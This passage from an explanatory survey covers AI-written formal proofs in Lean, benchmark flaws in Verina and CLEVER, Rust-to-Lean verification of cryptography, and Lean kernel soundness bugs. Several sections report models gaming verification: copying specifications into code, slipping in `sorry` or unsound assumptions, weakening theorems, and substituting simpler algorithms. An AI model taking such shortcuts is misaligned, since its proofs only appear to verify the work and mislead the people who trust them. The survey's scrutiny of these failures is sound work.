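Yao also tried to improve on the plain agent with tree search. In the first design, a parent agent sent out sub-agents to continue from partial proofs. With GPT-5.4 and the same 50 calls, it solved 67.7% of the Verina tasks. The sub-agents had no record of earlier library searches and spent much of their time repeating them. A later design passed on the full conversation and reached 87.8%, still below the plain agent's 96.3%. Gloeckle and colleagues split proofs into subgoals for separate agents, which helped only one of the four models they compared. EasyProver suggests that delegation can work well with a stronger model and many more agents.

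A faulty reference program doesn't matter in vericoding, because the model never has to prove anything about it. In the task about the most frequent numbers, for example, a model can write its own program that follows the tie rule. A vericoding task is impossible only if no program can meet the specification. Yao's 96.3% is therefore hard to compare with Aristotle's 84.7%.

Vericoding also lets a model copy its program from the specification, a shortcut that isn't available when the code is already given. Ye and colleagues tried to write specifications that could not serve as programs, but Gloeckle and colleagues found that many of them can. For example, one Verina task is to count the numbers below a threshold, and its post-condition requires the result to equal an expression that calculates the count. Copying that expression into the program makes the proof trivial.

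To prevent this, Gloeckle and colleagues required imperative code, which uses loops and variables that change, and had a language model reject programs that left the work to a library function. In one test, this lowered GPT-5's success rate from 75.1% to 51.9%. Yao's checks looked for `sorry`, new axioms and similar tricks, so they would not catch a copied specification. Some of the 96.3% is therefore probably due to copying. Gloeckle and colleagues raise the same doubt about Aristotle's score, but the doubt is weaker there because Aristotle had to work with the reference code.

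The WybeCoder system sends routine proof steps to an SMT solver and has a model write the rest in Lean. Its best result was 74.1%, with Opus 4.5 making 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each. That score counts 12 tasks for which the model proved that no program could meet the specification. Without them, WybeCoder wrote and verified programs for about 128 of the 189 tasks (68%).

Some of these models may have scored higher because they had seen benchmark tasks in training. Yao points out that GPT-5.4's stated knowledge cutoff, 31 August 2025, predates the vericoding benchmark's September release. But Verina had been public since May. Still, GPT-5.4 also solved 87.1% of a set of large-number arithmetic tasks that the vericoding team had written from scratch, so familiarity with Verina can't be the main reason for its overall score.

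### Conflicting counts of faulty tasks

These studies found different numbers of faulty tasks in Verina. Harmonic disproved 23 theorems, while Sosso and colleagues' provers identified six faulty tasks. Sosso and colleagues treated the other 183 tasks as sound, but some of these may also have had false theorems, since the best prover left 24 of them unproved.

The 12 disproofs by Gloeckle and colleagues are stronger than Harmonic's. They show that for some valid input x, every possible output y violates the post-condition:

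∃x. P(x) ∧ ∀y. ¬Q(x, y)

If this held for 12 of the specifications Yao used, no model could have solved more than 177 tasks, but GPT-5.4 solved 182. The most likely explanation is that the specifications differed. Gloeckle and colleagues had translated theirs into Velvet, a framework for verifying imperative programs in Lean, and the maintainers have corrected parts of the dataset over time.

All of these counts could also be too low, because a specification that is too weak leaves the theorem true, with nothing to disprove.

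### The CLEVER audit

An audit of CLEVER, the other Lean benchmark from May 2025, shows how many errors can remain despite proofs. CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each one, a model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to the reference specification, then writes code and proves that the code meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, no model completed all the steps on more than one problem.

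Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every problem. An agent that believed a task was impossible had to explain why. From these explanations, the researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The verdicts were based on Claude's runs, but the other two agents independently flagged nearly all of the same problems. An earlier check with property-based testing had found only 18 defective problems.

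Of the 80 errors, 48 were slips in expressing the requirement in Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to require that if a list is not empty, the result is its largest element. Written with "and", it also requires the list not to be empty. This is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the English description.

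Trying to prove code correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude still proved code correct against 34 of them, more often when the error made the specification too weak. Verina's disproofs have probably missed such errors too, though they may be rarer than in CLEVER because the Verina team checked its reference specifications against negative tests.

The audit also found a problem with comparing specifications to a single reference, as Verina does. A description often leaves something open, such as the output for an unusual input, so a model can write a reasonable specification that doesn't match the reference. Even for the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote specifications it judged valid for 78 but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. Asking Claude for several readings of each description hardly helped. Across 105 problems, only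 15 of its 290 candidates matched the reference.

The opposite error is also possible. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either, even if they describe completely different tasks. Sosso and colleagues recommend clearer descriptions and a check that at least one program meets each specification.

The scoring method greatly affects the results. By CLEVER's own standard, Claude solved 59 of the 161 problems from start to finish. When the researchers let Claude prove its code against its own specification, and counted every specification it judged valid, it solved 151. The higher figure depends on Claude's judgement, although the researchers inspected its work. They cite a score of 54.0% on CLEVER's correctness proofs alone for Goedel-Code-Prover, a model trained to break verification goals into lemmas.

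### Specifications and the end-to-end task in 2026

Scores for writing specifications have risen as well, though not as far as the best proof scores. AuXSpec's 84.5% is one of two high results from 2026. The other is 86.6%, which Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, achieved with Opus 4.5 and a method called VeriSpecGen. (Zhe Ye is the first author of both this paper and the original Verina paper.)

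VeriSpecGen has the model split the description into small requirements and write tests for each one. For the task of finding the most frequent element of a list, the requirements might be that the list is not empty, that no other element appears more often, and that a certain rule decides ties. If the specification accepts the wrong answer for [1, 2], where both elements appear once, the failed test is linked to the tie rule, so the model rewrites only that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new ones that the specification fails.

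The expected outputs for these tests come from running a reference program. Verina's standard SpecGen task provides no such program, so the 86.6% is not strictly comparable with o3's 52.3% in 2025. If a bug in the program produces a wrong output for a test, the model may also change a correct specification to match that output.

The near-complete scores on Verina are all for proofs, or for code and proofs written to a given specification. The only published score for the end-to-end task appears to be o3's 3.2% from the original paper.

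## What such proofs guarantee, and the move to larger programs in 2026

Some AI safety researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about the code it writes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper from May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems that come with quantified safety guarantees. The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
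- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin. The safety specification might require blood sugar to stay above a certain level, and the verifier might prove that the chance of it falling below that level is under one in a million per day.

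Verina covers the verifier, but only in a simple case. Its programs just turn inputs into outputs, so proofs about them don't need a model of the physical world. SpecGen involves writing specifications, but only for operations on things like arrays and strings, and no Verina task requires a definition of harm.

The main reason for optimism is cost. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recall in *The proof is in the spec* that experts took years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. In September 2026, a team led from Microsoft used AI agents to verify 16,700 lines of cryptographic code and put the average cost at a few dollars per line, according to Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*.

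Critics reply that modelling the world accurately is harder than proving claims about the model. In his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour. A proof applies to a model of the world, and nobody can model biology or society precisely enough for a strong guarantee.

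A world model might still be useful without being exact if its designers make it overestimate the danger, much as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect. This works for an insulin pump, where the relevant effects are few and well studied. The approach is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which could cause harm through the decisions of the people it talks to, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve that problem.

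### The statement of the theorem

The same difficulty exists on a smaller scale in ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that AI writes proofs easily. Their company sells this expertise, but they give good examples.

In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked a model to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is never true and Lean accepts any conclusion from it, including the wrong one. A specification with the pre-condition `False` has the same defect. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

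People make such mistakes too, as Verina's false theorems and the CLEVER audit showed. A blog post for mathematicians, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
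3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A computer can do most of the checking for the last three questions. For the third, Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes a hidden `sorry` or an added axiom. Answering the first question takes a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

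Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics results published with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Verina's specifications are much easier to read, with a median length of four lines.

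### From Rust to Lean

Verina's programs are written in Lean, so a proof is directly about the program. Most software is written in other languages, and someone has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it there. If the translation is wrong, the proof is about a program that differs from the original.

Language models are unreliable at translating code into formal models. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in Etcd, a distributed database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm. This formal model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code.

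Aeneas avoids this by translating Rust into Lean with fixed rules. Ho and colleagues illustrate it with a function simplified from ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys designed to resist quantum computers. The function computes the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. Division is slow, so the code multiplies x by 1,290,168 (2³² ÷ 3,329, rounded up) and drops the last 32 bits to get the quotient. It then subtracts the quotient times 3,329 from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

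The Rust code uses 64-bit integers, so a multiplication could overflow and the subtraction could go below zero. In the Lean version, each of these steps either returns a number or fails. The theorem is that for every x below 6,658, no step fails and the result is the correct remainder. A proof in this style would have caught the overflow bug in Java's binary search.

Ho and colleagues applied this method to both deployed and experimental Rust code for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. People must review the main theorems and the 2,800 lines of core specifications and hardware assumptions, but not the proofs, which run to about 125,000 lines. An early part of the work took about six months. By September 2026, adding another algorithm took about a week of work by an agent and a few days of human review.

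The proofs exposed bugs. One function in the code for FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method, compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers. It should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. It collects every differing bit in a number called `diff`, then subtracts 1 and shifts right, but the code shifted by 8 bits instead of 16. If the arrays differed in all 16 bit positions, `diff` was 65,535 and the function returned 255, as if they were equal. The program could then return a value that depends on a secret when it should have rejected the message. Testing can also find such bugs. The SymCrypt team independently found another of these bugs, in its SHA-3 code, by comparing outputs.

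Cryptography is well suited to such proofs because detailed public standards already define what the code should do. The guarantee still depends on the Rust compiler and the translation tools being correct, and on the Lean descriptions of certain processor instructions matching the hardware. It also doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from how long the code takes to run.

An earlier project shows how quickly the agents' share of the work grew. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work on eight pieces of production cryptography for the Ethereum Foundation. For one function, the team stated six theorems. Logical Intelligence's Aleph proved two in February 2026, and the other four still contained `sorry` in May. People had to find the loop invariants, whereas SymCrypt's agents wrote these too.

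Klaus and colleagues also ran into code that Aeneas could not translate. In one case they rewrote the core of a general function as a simpler function for 64-bit integers and verified the simpler function. They describe the two as equivalent, but the proof covers only the rewritten version.

Bugs often occur just outside the verified part of the code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that had been promoted as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes mismatches between Rust code and its translation by the tool Hax. Klaus and colleagues used Hax for several targets, but only on simple functions for which they considered the translation reliable.

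Software without a standard is harder to verify, because nobody has written down what it should do. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents translate parts of the main Python interpreter into 613,318 lines of Lean. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved properties of it. By November 2026 they had covered about 16% of the interpreter and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The proofs are about the translations, so they don't guarantee that Python itself is correct, but they were a good way to find bugs.

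### Bugs in Lean's kernel

All of this assumes that Lean rejects false proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated data types, which made it possible to prove `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's creator writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

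Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, had also accepted the file. It checked the part that Lean missed, but the version used was a week old and had a different bug, which the file exploited as well. Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote at the time that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Soon afterward, an OpenAI researcher used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them, according to de Moura.

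These bugs are unlikely to have affected Verina scores, because a file can only trigger them by sending unusual declarations straight to the kernel, which ordinary proofs don't do. A model could do this on purpose, but Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that no AI agent he had seen tried to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Simpler cheating is more common, and Ho and colleagues found that models still tried to add unsound assumptions or weaken the theorem.

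The search for bugs continued through the summer. Lean's September release fixed three soundness problems that developers had found by using AI to attack the kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings. The bug made Lean display a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

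In October, Lean began to ship with a checker that has been proved consistent. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

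The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs both checkers alongside the official kernel and two other independent checkers, nanoda and lean4lean.

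With these tools, a kernel bug is probably the smallest of the remaining risks for a program like Verina's.

### AlgoVeri and Lean4Commit0

Verina covers only short programs in Lean. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers harder programs and more languages. It has 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as red-black trees and maximum flow, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model writes the code and the proof.

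Many of these programs are hard to verify because they have to preserve a property of a whole structure. In a red-black tree, for example, every path from the root to the bottom must pass through the same number of black nodes. It is fairly easy to check one small rearrangement of the tree, but much harder to prove that insertion as a whole preserves this property.

In the table, the first figure is the share of solutions that the verifier accepted. The second is the share that the verifier accepted and a language model judged to use the requested algorithm.

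| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

The models' results depended on the language. In Dafny, they could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus they often got stuck on syntax, and in Lean they had to find proof steps themselves and sometimes invented lemmas. Stronger models have since replaced all three models, so the scores are a better guide to how the languages compare than to what AI can do now.

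The two figures differ partly because some solutions bypassed the proof with `sorry` or a contradictory assumption. Others had valid proofs, but for a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, such as a version of union-find (a structure for tracking connected groups) without the step that makes it fast. These programs still meet their specifications, which don't cover speed.

Lean4Commit0 is closer to everyday software. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it by describing in Lean the behaviour of core functions from 108 open-source libraries, 65 of them in Python. The model has to fill in 511 functions and 519 proofs, and some of the theorems connect several functions. In the tasks based on Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines, one theorem is that looking up an option after a user sets it must return a value. Another is that a higher-priority setting must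 override a lower-priority one.

Li and colleagues tested their specifications against the original library's behaviour and against deliberately altered versions, which a good specification should reject. But the model writes a new Lean program, so a successful proof doesn't verify Fabric itself.

The same paper introduces a method, P³, in which the agent plans the program and its proof together. For example, a short program can find the largest number in a list by scanning it and keeping a running maximum, but its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value. A recursive program that handles the first element separately from the rest has a simpler proof, because the proof follows the same steps as the code. An agent that plans both can recognize this difference before it writes anything.

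Across four models on Verina, AlgoVeri and Lean4Commit0, P³ solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two ordinary agent methods. Planning only the program was 3.3 to 8.3 points less effective than planning both.

### Proving that a faster program is equivalent

Another way around the specification problem is to start from a program that people already accept. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had agents rewrite programs to run faster and prove that the new version f′ always gives the same result as the old version f:

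∀x. f(x) = f′(x)

Zhe Ye is also the first author of this work. The experiment used Verina's 189 reference programs but not its specifications. The Verina team had written the programs for correctness rather than speed. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 programs and proved them equivalent to the originals on all valid inputs.

One of these programs finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence. At each number, the original tries both taking and skipping it, so on an increasing list of n numbers it explores about 2ⁿ possibilities. The agent's version fills a table with the best length from each position, which takes about n² steps. It ran more than 4,000 times faster in the test. To prove the two versions equivalent, the agent needed a lemma connecting the table to the original recursion for every remaining part of the list and every previously chosen number.

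Most improvements were far smaller. The median speedup was about 12%, and 38 programs became more than twice as fast. Timing noise can produce apparent gains of this size even between identical programs, although the researchers reduced it by running nine paired trials. The proofs guarantee that the results match but don't cover speed.

If a reference program is wrong, as some of Verina's have been, a faster version proved equivalent to it will be wrong in the same way. The method therefore best suits programs that people have already tested thoroughly.

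Repository-scale benchmarks such as VeriSoftBench and Vero check correctness but not speed, so Ye, Ghai and colleagues also built a system for trying the method on whole applications. It translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and compares the translations with the originals on many inputs. In 17 translated applications, agents made 92 proved improvements, and 47 of 51 test scenarios ran faster. The average speedup was limited to 12% because the rewritten functions accounted for only part of the running time.

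Even after optimization, the Lean applications took on average almost seven times as long to run as the originals. The proofs show that the optimized versions behave like the first Lean translations, but those translations were only tested against the original programs.
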